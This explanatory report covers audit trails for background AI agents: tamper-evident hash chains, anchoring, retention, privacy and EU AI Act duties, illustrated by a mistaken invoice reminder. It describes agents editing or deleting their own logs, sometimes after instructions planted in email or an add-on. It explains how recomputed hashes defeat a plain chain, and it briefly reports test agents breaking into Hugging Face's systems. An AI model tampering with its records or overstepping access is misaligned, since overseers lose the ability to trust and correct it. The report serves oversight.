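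This list is based on judgement, and nobody has tested it on users. Denied permissions are the weakest entry, because a badly configured agent could trigger notices about harmless refusals every night. If that happens, the owner should fix the permissions rather than turn off the notice.

Putting a few lines of notices in the conversation each night is worth the small number of extra tokens the model has to process. If a product showed the notices only on the screen, the agent in the chat wouldn't know about the emails when the owner asked about them.

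### A better report from the invoice run

Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should state what the agent did, under what conditions it checked the result and what remains unchecked. Suppose the missing payment came from the customer's parent company. The morning message could then read:

> **Invoice check, 02:00: three reminders sent**
>
> - Alder Ltd, invoice 1041, €620
> - Birch & Co, invoice 1038, €1,150
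> - Cole Ltd, invoice 1029, €480
>
> The bank export ends at 15:00 yesterday. Later payments were not checked.
>
> One payment matched no invoice: €1,150 from Birch Holdings.
>
> One recent email from these customers: Birch & Co, yesterday at 09:12.
>
> Open the sent emails | Open the full record

The owner now has several chances to notice the mistake. They may remember that Birch has paid, which would expose the mistake whichever agent made it. The unmatched payment is for exactly the amount of Birch's invoice, and the email from Birch is one click away. If the payment had arrived in the evening, the owner could have told from the time of the export that the agent couldn't have seen it.

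Ordinary software can produce almost all of this message. The mail server has the recipients, the export has its end time, and a simple program can list recent emails from the three customers and payments without a matching invoice. This makes the message more reliable than a longer summary from the agent, which could repeat the agent's own mistake.

The message still arrives after the emails have gone out, so the owner has a chance to apologize before Birch complains but can't prevent the reminder. Since an unpaid invoice can wait until morning, the firm could have the agent prepare the emails at 02:00 and hold them until the owner approves the list. The message would then begin "three reminders ready to send", and the owner could remove Birch before any emails went out.

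## Protecting the record against alteration and loss

Software can build a reliable morning message for the invoice owner only if the record it draws on still exists and nobody has changed it. That depends first on who writes the record and who else can access it.

### Why the harness should write it

In *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, Massey (2025) describes trying to get Claude to keep a complete transcript of each long session. Massey put detailed instructions in Claude Code's standing instruction file, but Claude sometimes failed to keep a transcript and sometimes wrote a summary instead. Many rounds of rewording didn't help. Massey then learned from a web search that Claude Code already stored every session in full. Claude had never mentioned this, although Massey had asked repeatedly.

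This was one person's experience in November 2025, and newer models probably follow such instructions more reliably. But a transcript written by the agent would still repeat its mistakes, as its summaries do. The harness copies the text that passed through it, so a reader can compare the bank export with the agent's version of it.

The harness is also well placed to do this. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post, it handles all text before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs. The exception is Codex's encrypted instructions, which the harness handles but cannot read.

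### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Even a complete and accurate log can be altered if the harness stores it where the agent can change it. Claude Code's transcripts are ordinary files in the user's home folder, so an agent that can run commands as that user may be able to edit or delete them. It could do so without a bad motive, for example if someone asked it to free up disk space or if it followed an instruction hidden in an email. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to modify `MEMORY.md`, a file that influences its later sessions. Although that file isn't a log, the finding shows how text from a third party can lead an agent to change its own stored files.

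Suppose the invoice log contains no reminder to Birch. If the agent could have edited the log, the missing entry is weak evidence that no reminder was sent, because the owner can't tell whether the agent removed it.

The simplest protection is to limit where the agent can write. OpenAI's internal settings require Codex to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment, with either read-only access or permission to write to the workspace. The agent's commands should then be unable to alter or delete a log stored outside the workspace.

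A recorder can also run as a separate program. In March 2026 NVIDIA announced OpenShell, which sits between an agent and the systems it uses. It enforces its rules and keeps an audit trail outside the agent's process. NVIDIA says OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex can all run inside it without modification.

Separation matters most for agents that run all the time. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* (November 2026) describes how the company runs such agents by combining trusted control-plane services with Codex's sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability. (A control plane manages the workers in a system but does none of their work.) This combination makes sense for record-keeping because a service outside the sandbox can keep recording even if the agent inside misbehaves, and an agent with its own identity can appear in the log under its own name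 instead of a shared account's.

Developers who build on Claude Code can have its software kit copy each session to their own storage, such as a database. Anthropic lists compliance and audit among the reasons to do this, because the developer's own access controls then apply. The copy protects the record only if the agent can't change that storage too. The program that makes the copies should therefore use a login that can add entries but not alter or delete them, and the agent's commands shouldn't be able to read that login.

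Settings that control where records are sent need the same protection as the record files. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 of Claude Code fixed a fault in its beta tracing that let a lower-level setting send traces somewhere other than the monitoring system an administrator had set. Traces could have been missing from that system without anyone editing a record.

### Four levels of integrity

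Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on a four-step scale:

| Level | Protection | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign |
| 1 | Append-only | The storage refuses to delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry is mathematically tied to the one before, so a change breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | A digital signature lets an outsider check the entries without relying on the system that produced them |

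An ordinary database table is at level 0, and so are Claude Code's local transcripts. Claude Code only appends to the transcripts, but nothing stops another program from rewriting them.

The scale ranks techniques, but a firm also has to consider where it keeps the log. An append-only log in a separate account is probably better evidence than a hash-chained file that the agent can overwrite. Signatures have a similar weakness if the agent can use the signing key, because it can then sign false entries.

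Protection also has to start early. If the invoice firm signs last month's log today, the signature can show whether anyone changes the log afterward, but not whether anyone changed it last week.

Few systems seem to reach the upper levels. Nian and colleagues compared other published research on agents and auditing and found that only two of the approaches gave their records any cryptographic protection. Commercial products, which fall outside that research, could do better.

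### A chain of three records

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a text, which changes if the text does. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash together:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, record_i)

H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The end of the invoice run might produce this chain. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

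| Record | Text | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 02:04:10, reminder sent to Alder Ltd | h_1 = H(h_0, record 1) = `7c1e` |
| 2 | 02:04:12, reminder sent to Birch & Co | h_2 = H(`7c1e`, record 2) = `91ab` |
| 3 | 02:04:15, reminder sent to Cole Ltd | h_3 = H(`91ab`, record 3) = `e05d` |

After Birch complains, someone changes record 2 to "reminder to Birch & Co held back". To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning. Record 1 still gives `7c1e`. The new text of record 2 gives `3f72`, but the stored hash is `91ab`, so the program reports a fault there.

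The person who made the edit might also replace `91ab` with `3f72`. Record 2 then passes, but record 3 fails because H(`3f72`, record 3) = `b846` and the stored hash is `e05d`.

If the editor replaces `e05d` as well, the entire chain passes. A plain hash chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can recalculate all the later hashes, almost instantly for a log of this size. The chain can catch a careless edit on its own, but catching a careful one requires either a copy of `e05d` where the editor can't reach it or entries signed with a key the editor doesn't have.

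### What an intact chain leaves open

An unaltered chain can still give a false picture of the run, because the recorder may have missed some actions. If a subagent could send email with a shell command as well as with the recorded email tool, a fourth reminder might never have entered the log, and the three records above would still pass. The owner could find it only in the mail server's own list.

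An entry may also have been false when the recorder wrote it. If the bank subagent reported "no payment from Birch", the chain preserves that report exactly but doesn't show that it is true. An attacker who takes over the computer could even invent every later entry and still give each one a correct hash.

A hash chain also does not show where the log should end. If someone removes record 3 along with its hash, the first two records still pass verification.

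Start and end markers help show when the end of a log is missing. The recorder writes a start marker when the run begins and an end marker, with the number of records in between, when it finishes. If the invoice log has a start marker but no end marker, either the run crashed or someone cut the log short. An end marker that gives 20 records when the file contains 19 is a clearer sign that a record was lost or removed.

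Deleting a whole run also removes both of its markers. Numbering the runs consecutively would expose the deletion, since a jump from run 212 to run 214 shows that run 213 is missing. The scheduler's history is another check, provided the person who deleted the run can't edit it.

Nian and colleagues suggest that each phase of a run may need similar markers. An entry showing that the approval step began and ended without a request would explain why a log contains no approvals. The markers would have to come from a recorder that the agent can't bypass.

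### Anchoring the chain outside the firm

Anchoring means placing a copy of the latest hash with somebody outside the system. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare the usual options by what a later reader has to trust:

| Anchor | What the reader has to trust |
| --- | --- |
| A signed summary given to the other party | The operator's signing key |
| A transparency log, which is a public list that only grows | Whoever runs the list |
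| A timestamping service | Whoever runs the service |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it |

They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal checks. They consider a timestamping service or transparency log suitable for two parties who have already agreed whom to trust, and recommend a blockchain only when there is no such agreement, for example when one company's agent gave work to another's and both companies deny responsibility. The invoice firm's problem with Birch is a mistaken email about €1,150, so write-once storage is probably enough, with a timestamp if the firm expects a dispute.

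An anchor also exposes a forked log, which is harder to detect than an edited one. The firm could keep two complete logs, one with the reminder to Birch and one without, and show them to different people. Each would pass every check on its own, but only one could match the hash the firm had already deposited elsewhere.

An anchor protects only the entries recorded before it. An attacker who takes over at 02:10 can rewrite everything since the last anchor. *Agent Flight Recorder* anchors after a fixed number of events, with 100 as its main example. At one event per second, that leaves less than two minutes of the record unprotected. The invoice run takes about 20 actions a night, so the same setting would leave up to five nights unprotected. A small scheduled job should instead anchor at the end of every run.

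### What recording and checking cost

The two available measurements suggest that these protections slow the agent down very little, though designers might still avoid them because they expect a larger delay.

Aegis, the program that checks and records each tool call before it runs, chains and signs its records, which puts it at the highest integrity level. In a test reported by Nian and colleagues, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. The added time was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95 percent of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent. These times include extracting the call's text, sending it to Aegis and back, checking for signs of risk and applying the firm's rules.

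At the median delay, the invoice run's 20 actions would take about a sixth of a second longer in total. A single reply from a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds, so nobody would notice. However, some of the researchers built Aegis, and a test of consecutive calls doesn't show what happens when hundreds of agents use it at once.

The blocking feature could cause users more trouble than the delay does. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. If that rate applied to the invoice job and the errors were independent, Aegis would flag a harmless call on about one night in five. The job might then stop, because nobody would be awake to approve the call.

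### How Agent Flight Recorder works

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured each layer of protection separately, which shows what each one adds. Their prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, handles a tool call as follows:

1. It intercepts the call and creates an event with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources behind the action, the software versions, and which agent delegated the work.
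2. It converts the event to a format that allows only one way of writing the same content.
3. It adds the hash of the previous event.
4. After every 100 events, it combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
5. It combines that root with the result from the previous group and posts the new hash to a blockchain.

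The fixed format in the second step prevents false alarms. Two programs can store the same record with its fields in a different order, and the hashes won't match even though nobody has changed the content. This can happen with agent transcripts, because Anthropic explicitly allows the storage behind its software kit to reorder fields. A firm that wants to chain those transcripts should convert each entry to a fixed format before hashing it.

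The Merkle tree makes it possible to check one event without the others. To prove that an event belongs to a group of 100, the firm needs only about seven other hashes. The recorder encrypts each event's contents with a separate key. The firm could therefore show Birch the entry about its reminder, and prove the entry is original, without revealing anything about Alder or Cole.

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning. The researchers argue that reasoning varies too much between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

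They tested five versions on 10,000 simulated events, each version adding one layer to the last:

| Version | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forked logs detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 100% | 0% |
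| Merkle tree added | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchor added | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with the plain log, the full system added about 27 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 240 bytes per event. The paper describes it as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are its total time and size. Preparing an anchor took roughly 30 milliseconds, but this happened only at the end of each group, and a finished product could do it in the background. When the researchers replayed 38 events from five real coding sessions, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

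The researchers tried each edit and deletion at ten places in the log, and the hash chain detected 90 percent of them, missing only those at the last event. In their design, each event stores the hash of the previous event, so nothing covers the last event until the Merkle tree includes it.

The same result implies that the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged, because recalculating them, as in the invoice example, would have defeated the plain chain at every position. The perfect scores in the last two rows therefore come from fairly careless tampering. Against a careful attacker who controls the computer, nearly all the protection would come from the anchor or from another copy stored elsewhere.

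Anchoring can be cheap, depending on the blockchain. The researchers measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. Protecting 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network that runs on top of Ethereum and about $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those prices, a firm that anchored once a night would pay less than a dollar a year on the cheaper network and about $2,500 on Ethereum, though actual fees fluctuate a lot.

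The structured events also made the log much easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the correct field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the questions themselves, so the difference would probably be smaller in a real investigation.

None of this helps if the log itself disappears, because the blockchain holds only a hash of it.

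### Records that simply disappear

For most firms, routine deletion is probably a bigger threat than tampering. *Claude Code Adapter*, from the open-source monitoring project Apache SkyWalking, reports that Claude Code's prompt history on one machine listed 345 session IDs, and 330 of those sessions no longer had a transcript.

Claude Code's automatic cleanup probably explains most of the missing files. The figure isn't a loss rate for all sessions. The same machine still had 61 main transcripts, so most of the surviving sessions can't have been in the prompt history. But the figure shows that a list of past sessions can remain long after their contents are gone.

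The cleanup can also remove only part of a session. Of 41 session folders, 12 still had their subagents' files but had lost the main transcript. SkyWalking calls this a normal state. If this happened at the invoice firm, the owner would be able to read what both subagents did but could not tell whether their reports arrived or how the scheduled agent used them.

Default deletion periods vary widely:

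| Record | What happens by default |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's computer | Claude Code deletes them after 30 days |
| OpenClaw's isolated scheduled runs | OpenClaw removes the session entry after 24 hours and the run history after seven days |
| Copies in a developer's own storage, made with Anthropic's software kit | The kit never deletes them |
| OpenAI's copy of what a customer sends through its programming interface | OpenAI keeps it for 30 days, or not at all under a zero-retention agreement |
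| Anthropic's copy of prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models | Anthropic keeps it for 30 days |

If Birch's bookkeeper noticed the mistaken reminder five weeks later, the Claude Code transcripts would already be gone. On OpenClaw, the session entry might be gone by the night after the mistake.

The providers' copies are a poor backup. As Darinor points out, the provider decides when to delete its copy, and under a zero-retention agreement it may not have one. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company has kept its copy since 9 June 2026 for safety purposes. This applies even to organisations with zero-retention agreements, but it doesn't give them a transcript.

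A user can lengthen Claude Code's retention period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. Massey set it to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. This stops the routine cleanup but doesn't protect the record if the disk fails or the agent deletes the folder.

Software faults can destroy transcripts too. According to Anthropic, the version of Claude Code that fixed the tracing fault also fixed one in which a session could overwrite another transcript without warning. This happened when a change of folder moved the session to a place where a transcript with the same ID already existed. The setting that keeps files for 274 years doesn't prevent this kind of loss.

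### Making copies that are complete

Copying each session to separate storage guards against tampering and loss, but the copying can fail. Anthropic's kit writes to the local disk first, then sends the same entries to the developer's storage. If the storage rejects them, the kit makes up to two more attempts. It doesn't retry after a timeout, because the first attempt may still succeed. If it can't deliver the entries, the kit drops them, reports a `mirror_error` and lets the agent continue.

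Normally the local transcript still has the dropped entries. But when the kit resumes a session from the developer's storage, it deletes the local copy at the end of the run, so any dropped entries are lost permanently. A firm that resumes sessions this way should treat every `mirror_error` as urgent.

A firm can also copy the files itself, as Apache SkyWalking's collector does. The collector keeps what it has copied even after Claude Code deletes the original. SkyWalking's measurements point to several mistakes that a simpler copying script could make:

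- It might look only in the `subagents` folder. On the machine in question, that folder directly contained 107 subagent transcripts, and a full search found 2,910. Most of the others were in subfolders for workflows, which are larger jobs that Claude Code splits among many agents.
- It might copy a session once and consider it finished. One transcript had a gap of 659 hours, about 27 days, before someone resumed the session and Claude Code added more to the same file.
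- It might report success without having read everything. SkyWalking's own collector skips an unreadable folder inside a session and still reports that it has finished.

As soon as the invoice job ends, a short script could copy the whole session folder to write-once storage that the agent has no login for. The script could then count the transcripts. There should be three, one from the scheduled agent and one from each subagent, and the morning message should include a notice if there are more or fewer.

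Very little can replace lost records. Nian and colleagues describe a method that makes small changes to each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned between 82 and 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. But the firm has to turn the method on before the agents write anything, and it can only identify who wrote the text that survives. If the firm's copy of the bank export were gone, the method couldn't show whether the payment from Birch Holdings had been in it at two in the morning.

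## Setting who may read the record and how long it is kept

A complete record of the invoice run contains parts of the firm's mailbox and bank records, including the messages and payments of customers who had nothing to do with the mistake. It may contain passwords that somebody gave the agent. It also shows when the owner or an employee gave the agent work, and how they worded the request.

An auditor would want a complete record. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) argues that a session log should be as complete as the harness can make it, with prompts, reasoning, replies, and the arguments and results of every tool call. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists logged prompts among the places where agents expose private data, and warns that information shared with one agent may spread to others if access isn't suitably controlled.

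When a bank subagent quotes three payments in its report to a scheduled agent, those payments also end up in the scheduled agent's transcript. An employee allowed to read that transcript can then see bank data without having access to the account. The safest rule is to restrict each transcript as tightly as its most sensitive content requires.

### Passwords in stored transcripts

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched 45 VS Code Copilot sessions on one developer's computer for text that looked like a credential, such as an access token or a password setting. All the sessions were real work from between April and October 2026. The search found matches in 1,326 records (about 1.3 percent) across 16 sessions (more than a third), so sharing a whole session is much riskier than sharing one message from it.

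Only 44 of these records were prompts from the developer. The other 1,282 were the agent's own messages and tool arguments, because the agent repeated secrets in its replies and commands. Someone who pastes a password into a chat once may therefore have to find many copies of it.

Some matches may be harmless, since an example password in a manual looks like a real one. The stricter search, for known token formats, produced 208 matches from five different tokens. The rate could be very different for other people and products. Still, five exposed tokens on one machine is a real problem, and Khan and K S want the affected credentials replaced before anyone uses the records more widely.

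Other evidence is less systematic. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes users typing credentials directly into AI chats, where they can leak through the chat logs. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (2026) describes a scanner that the developer Willison wrote out of worry that publishing Claude Code transcripts might reveal a key.

All three sources looked for passwords and keys. Personal data, such as a customer's name or the reason they can't pay, is harder to count automatically, but an agent that reads a mailbox presumably stores some on almost every run.

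### What each reader needs

The user, the employer, the vendor and an outside auditor have different reasons to look at a run. These would be sensible defaults:

| Reader | What they need | What they should not get by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Everything their own agent did, read and wrote | Passwords, and data they could not open directly |
| Operator or employer | Who set up each job, its permissions, its effects outside the company, and failures | The text of employees' prompts, and rankings of employees |
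| Vendor | Software versions, error types and token counts | Stored contents, unless a customer sends them to get a fault fixed |
| Outside auditor | The full record of the runs under review, with a way to check that nobody altered it | Access to every other run |

The first two rows hardly matter in the invoice firm, where the owner is both user and operator, but they matter more in a large company. Employees there who think a manager reads every prompt may stop asking the agent questions that reveal what they don't know. They may also move the work to a personal account, where the company has no record of it.

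An employer will sometimes need to read what the agents wrote, such as when a customer complains about an email. The employer could require a stated reason and a second person's approval for this access, and then tell the employee about it. It may have to delay telling them if it suspects misconduct, but this should be an exception.

The vendor has to handle the contents, because its servers process them to run the model. The default can only limit what the vendor stores afterwards and which of its staff can open it. A firm should check the contract before assuming that its own copy is the only one.

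### What an employer can already see

GitLab, which hosts software projects for companies, has a dashboard in beta that collects agent activity across an organisation. It shows which agents ran, who used them, which projects they touched, and how many sessions and tool calls there were each day. For a session on GitLab's own agent platform, an administrator can also open the developer's prompt and download a copy that nobody can change.

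The dashboard also covers agents on developers' own machines. A setup command adds hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in a session, to Claude Code. An optional background job sends Cursor and Codex sessions to GitLab every 30 minutes. A developer might think a session is stored only on their laptop when the company already has a copy.

Access to the view requires the Owner role or a custom role with a specific permission. A developer with neither could therefore be unable to see what it shows about them, while a manager uses it to compare everyone's activity. Anthropic's Compliance API raises a similar issue.

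Such tools are useful when an agent damages a project and the company has to find out who started the agent and what it was allowed to do. But that requires opening only the session involved, so it doesn't justify routinely reading everyone's prompts. Employees should at least know what the company collects and who can open it.

### Ways to limit access, and what they cost

Removing sensitive text before storage is the most thorough way to keep it out of a record. Khan and K S's program, also called Soei, reads an agent's transcripts and builds a separate record from them. It keeps only the fields permitted for each kind of event, which by default excludes prompts, messages, commands and tool output. It then scans the remaining text for credentials and replaces any it finds with a label for the type of credential.

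The filtered record contained no credential matches and took up a fifth of the original space. Reading and filtering about 76 MB of transcripts took 2.34 seconds on one laptop core, which is fast enough to be practical. The main drawback is lost evidence. Like a trace without contents, the filtered record couldn't help the owner explain the mistaken reminder. The original transcripts also stay unfiltered on the disk until someone deletes them.

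A firm could instead store the contents and remove only the passwords. A scanner that looks for known formats can miss a password in an ordinary sentence, such as "the bank login is heron42". Willison's scanner avoids this by searching for the exact secrets its user supplies, including versions in common encodings. It can't find a secret the user forgot to supply, so a firm would do best to run both kinds of scanner.

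Removing names is riskier than removing passwords. If the firm's software had replaced Birch & Co with "customer 2" and Birch Holdings with "payer 7", readers of the transcript would not see the similarity between the names, which is the best clue to why the agent missed the payment. It is probably better to restrict who can read the text than to remove names from it.

Storing contents apart from metadata (times, session IDs, tool names and outcomes) makes it easier to restrict who can read the contents. An administrator can see that a job failed without reading anyone's email. The firm then has to secure two stores and keep the links between them working. Metadata can also be sensitive. Khan and K S report 195 occasions when the developer returned to a session after more than 30 minutes of inactivity, with a median gap of 150 minutes. An employer could produce a similar count from timestamps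 alone and use it as a kind of attendance record.

Encryption can protect the contents if the principal, here the invoice firm, holds the key. The vendor or a storage company can then store the file but not read it, which reverses the arrangement for Codex's instructions. If the firm loses the key, it loses the contents. The storage company can't search them or help with an investigation, and the model vendor still sees the text while the agent runs. In a larger company, the administrator whose jobs the record describes should not hold the key.

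The store should also record each time someone opens the contents, with the reader's name, the time and the reason. This takes little effort but is useful only if somebody other than the administrators checks it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) already requires something similar of organisations that use sensitive personal data to find bias in an AI system. They must control and document access to the data, then delete it when they no longer need it. That rule doesn't cover invoice logs, but it would be a good model for them.

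### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products where it affects safety. Four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
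| 14 | The provider | People must be able to oversee the system |
| 19 | The provider | It must keep the automatic logs that it controls |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | It must keep the logs that it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the official wording of the general duty. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Neither the general duty nor these purposes give the end user a right to read the log.

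The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. It also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* contains the matching log-keeping duty for providers, which likewise covers only logs under their control.

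These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

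The amendment also gives more power to one outside reader of the record, the AI Office, which is the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The office oversees many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which seems to include Codex and Claude Code. It can order a company to give it access to such a system and to retain the data needed to check compliance, and it can appoint independent auditors. A retention order could require a vendor to keep records it would otherwise delete.

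### Whether ordinary agents are covered

An ordinary personal assistant or coding agent doesn't normally fall under the logging duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act's list of sensitive uses is exhaustive. It covers only specific uses within eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. The list doesn't include writing software, managing a calendar or chasing unpaid invoices. The Act also exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes.

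A general-purpose agent can do many things, including some on the list. In the draft, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests the system is suitable for them. An assistant sold for "any office task" might count as high-risk because it could rank job applicants, even if most customers use it for invoices.

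Read strictly, this would cover a large share of the agents now on sale. But the draft isn't binding, and the final text may be narrower. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of 2026.

A firm may also acquire the duties of a provider if it takes a general agent that isn't high-risk and sets it up to choose between job applicants. Splitting the work among subagents doesn't avoid these duties, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Having a person approve each decision doesn't avoid them either, because human oversight is one of the duties.

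The invoice agent looks safe on this test. It would come closer to the list if the owner asked it to rate how likely customers were to pay, because credit scoring of individuals is a listed use. But Alder, Birch and Cole are companies, so rating them would probably still fall outside the list.

An AI system that reads the logs may be more likely to count as high-risk than the agent that produced them, because monitoring or evaluating workers is a listed high-risk use. An AI tool that scored developers on their sessions would probably qualify. The draft excludes tools that an employer uses only to protect company property and tools that warn only the worker about a possible mistake. The AI agent that helps OpenAI's security team investigate alerts might fit the first exclusion if nobody also used its findings to judge workers' performance.

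### Whether encrypted instructions break the Act

Vaughan argues that Codex's encrypted delegation messages create a gap under Article 12, because a company can't reconstruct a delegation decision without asking OpenAI to decrypt the messages. Vaughan says the rules would apply from 2 August 2026 and quotes a requirement for "full reconstructability of algorithmic decisions".

The date was already wrong when Vaughan's article appeared, because the EU had published the amendment a few days earlier. The quoted phrase isn't in the general duty or the three purposes, which require a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Vaughan took it from another website's summary of the legal article. Most people use Codex to write software, which isn't a listed use.

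The argument is stronger for a company that builds a high-risk system on Codex. Suppose it uses several agents to rank job applicants, and a subagent marks someone down for a career gap. To identify the risk, the company may need to know whether the parent agent told the subagent to do that, and the encrypted log wouldn't show this. The company might also count as the system's provider, in which case it couldn't simply leave the problem to OpenAI.

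Even then, encryption wouldn't automatically breach Article 12, because for some systems the subagent's readable tool calls and results may be enough to comply. No authority has had to decide this, because the duty hasn't taken effect yet. For now, Vaughan gives a good reason not to build a high-risk system this way, but doesn't show that ordinary Codex users are breaking the law.

A company may also have obligations outside the AI Act. Vaughan reports that FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, named auditability as one of three new risks from agents in 2026. The others were agents acting without human checks and agents exceeding their authority.

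### Logging standards

Article 12 leaves open which events to record and in what form. Two standards should eventually provide more detail. ISO, the international standards body, describes ISO/IEC 24970 as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The European draft, EN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what deployers need to monitor, and what information about logging belongs in the instructions for use.

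Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was finished in early June 2026. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was still out for comment. ISO later listed its standard in the last production steps, which take up to seven weeks, so it may be out by now. The European standard matters more for compliance because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

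### How long to keep each part

Data protection law applies whether or not an agent is high-risk, and the amended AI Act leaves it in force. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask for a copy of the data about them. An email from a named bookkeeper at Birch & Co is personal data, and so is an employee's prompt, but the total on Birch & Co's invoice isn't.

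"We might need it one day" is therefore a poor reason to keep every transcript for 274 years, which is what one user's setting for Claude Code would do. Deleting everything after a day would be easier to defend on privacy grounds, but the firm couldn't then answer a complaint. Since different parts of the record carry different risks, the invoice firm could set a separate period for each:

| Part of the record | Period | Reason |
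| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails the agent read, and the bank export | 60 days | Customers will probably dispute a reminder within this time |
| Delegation messages, final reports and approvals | Six months | They explain most decisions and usually reveal less about customers |
| Times, session IDs, models and outcomes | One year | They help the firm spot repeated failures |
| Everything from a disputed run | Until the dispute ends | The firm needs the evidence |

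These periods are a judgement about what suits one small firm. A company with a high-risk system would have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months unless another law provided otherwise, and a firm with slower customers might need to keep the bank export longer.

Deletion is difficult if the firm uses write-once storage, which is designed to prevent it. One solution is to encrypt the contents of each run with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The encrypted file remains, and a hash chain calculated from the encrypted text can still be verified, but nobody can read the emails. This works only if the firm destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups. A data protection authority might still ask why the firm keeps the file, so it is safer to choose storage that lets the firm set an expiry date for each kind of record when writing it.

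## Checking a background run after the fact

Suppose Birch's bookkeeper complains three days after the reminder. Under the retention periods above, every part of the record still exists, so the owner can find out what happened. The check has six steps:

1. State the question in a form that has a definite answer. "Did we remind Birch after its payment had arrived?" works better than "What went wrong?", because the owner can tell which records would settle it.
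2. List every session in the period from the harness's own storage, then check that the records contain what the question needs. Missing context, such as an absent instruction or outcome, is the most common obstacle to this work, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).
3. Build the tree of parents and children from the IDs that link the sessions. A dedicated field for delegation helps here, just as one for policy checks did in the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues. Without it, only about one in 13 matches from a text search for delegations was relevant.
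4. Compare the log with records that the agent did not write, such as the mail server's list of sent messages or the bank's own statement. For a coding agent, the equivalent is version control, which stores each change to a program. The agent can choose the name and date on a change, so the hosting service's list of uploads is better evidence. An email with no matching tool call means the log has a gap, and a tool call with no matching email means the message may never have left.
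5. Read the instructions and results at the point of failure. Start with the wrong action and work backwards until you reach an agent that had what it needed and still produced something wrong.
6. Give one of three verdicts on each question: complied, violated or undecidable. An undecidable verdict should name the missing field so that the firm can record it next time.

Much larger investigations rely on the same kinds of evidence. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside researchers used stored messages and transcripts to establish the order of events and how the agents had worked together.

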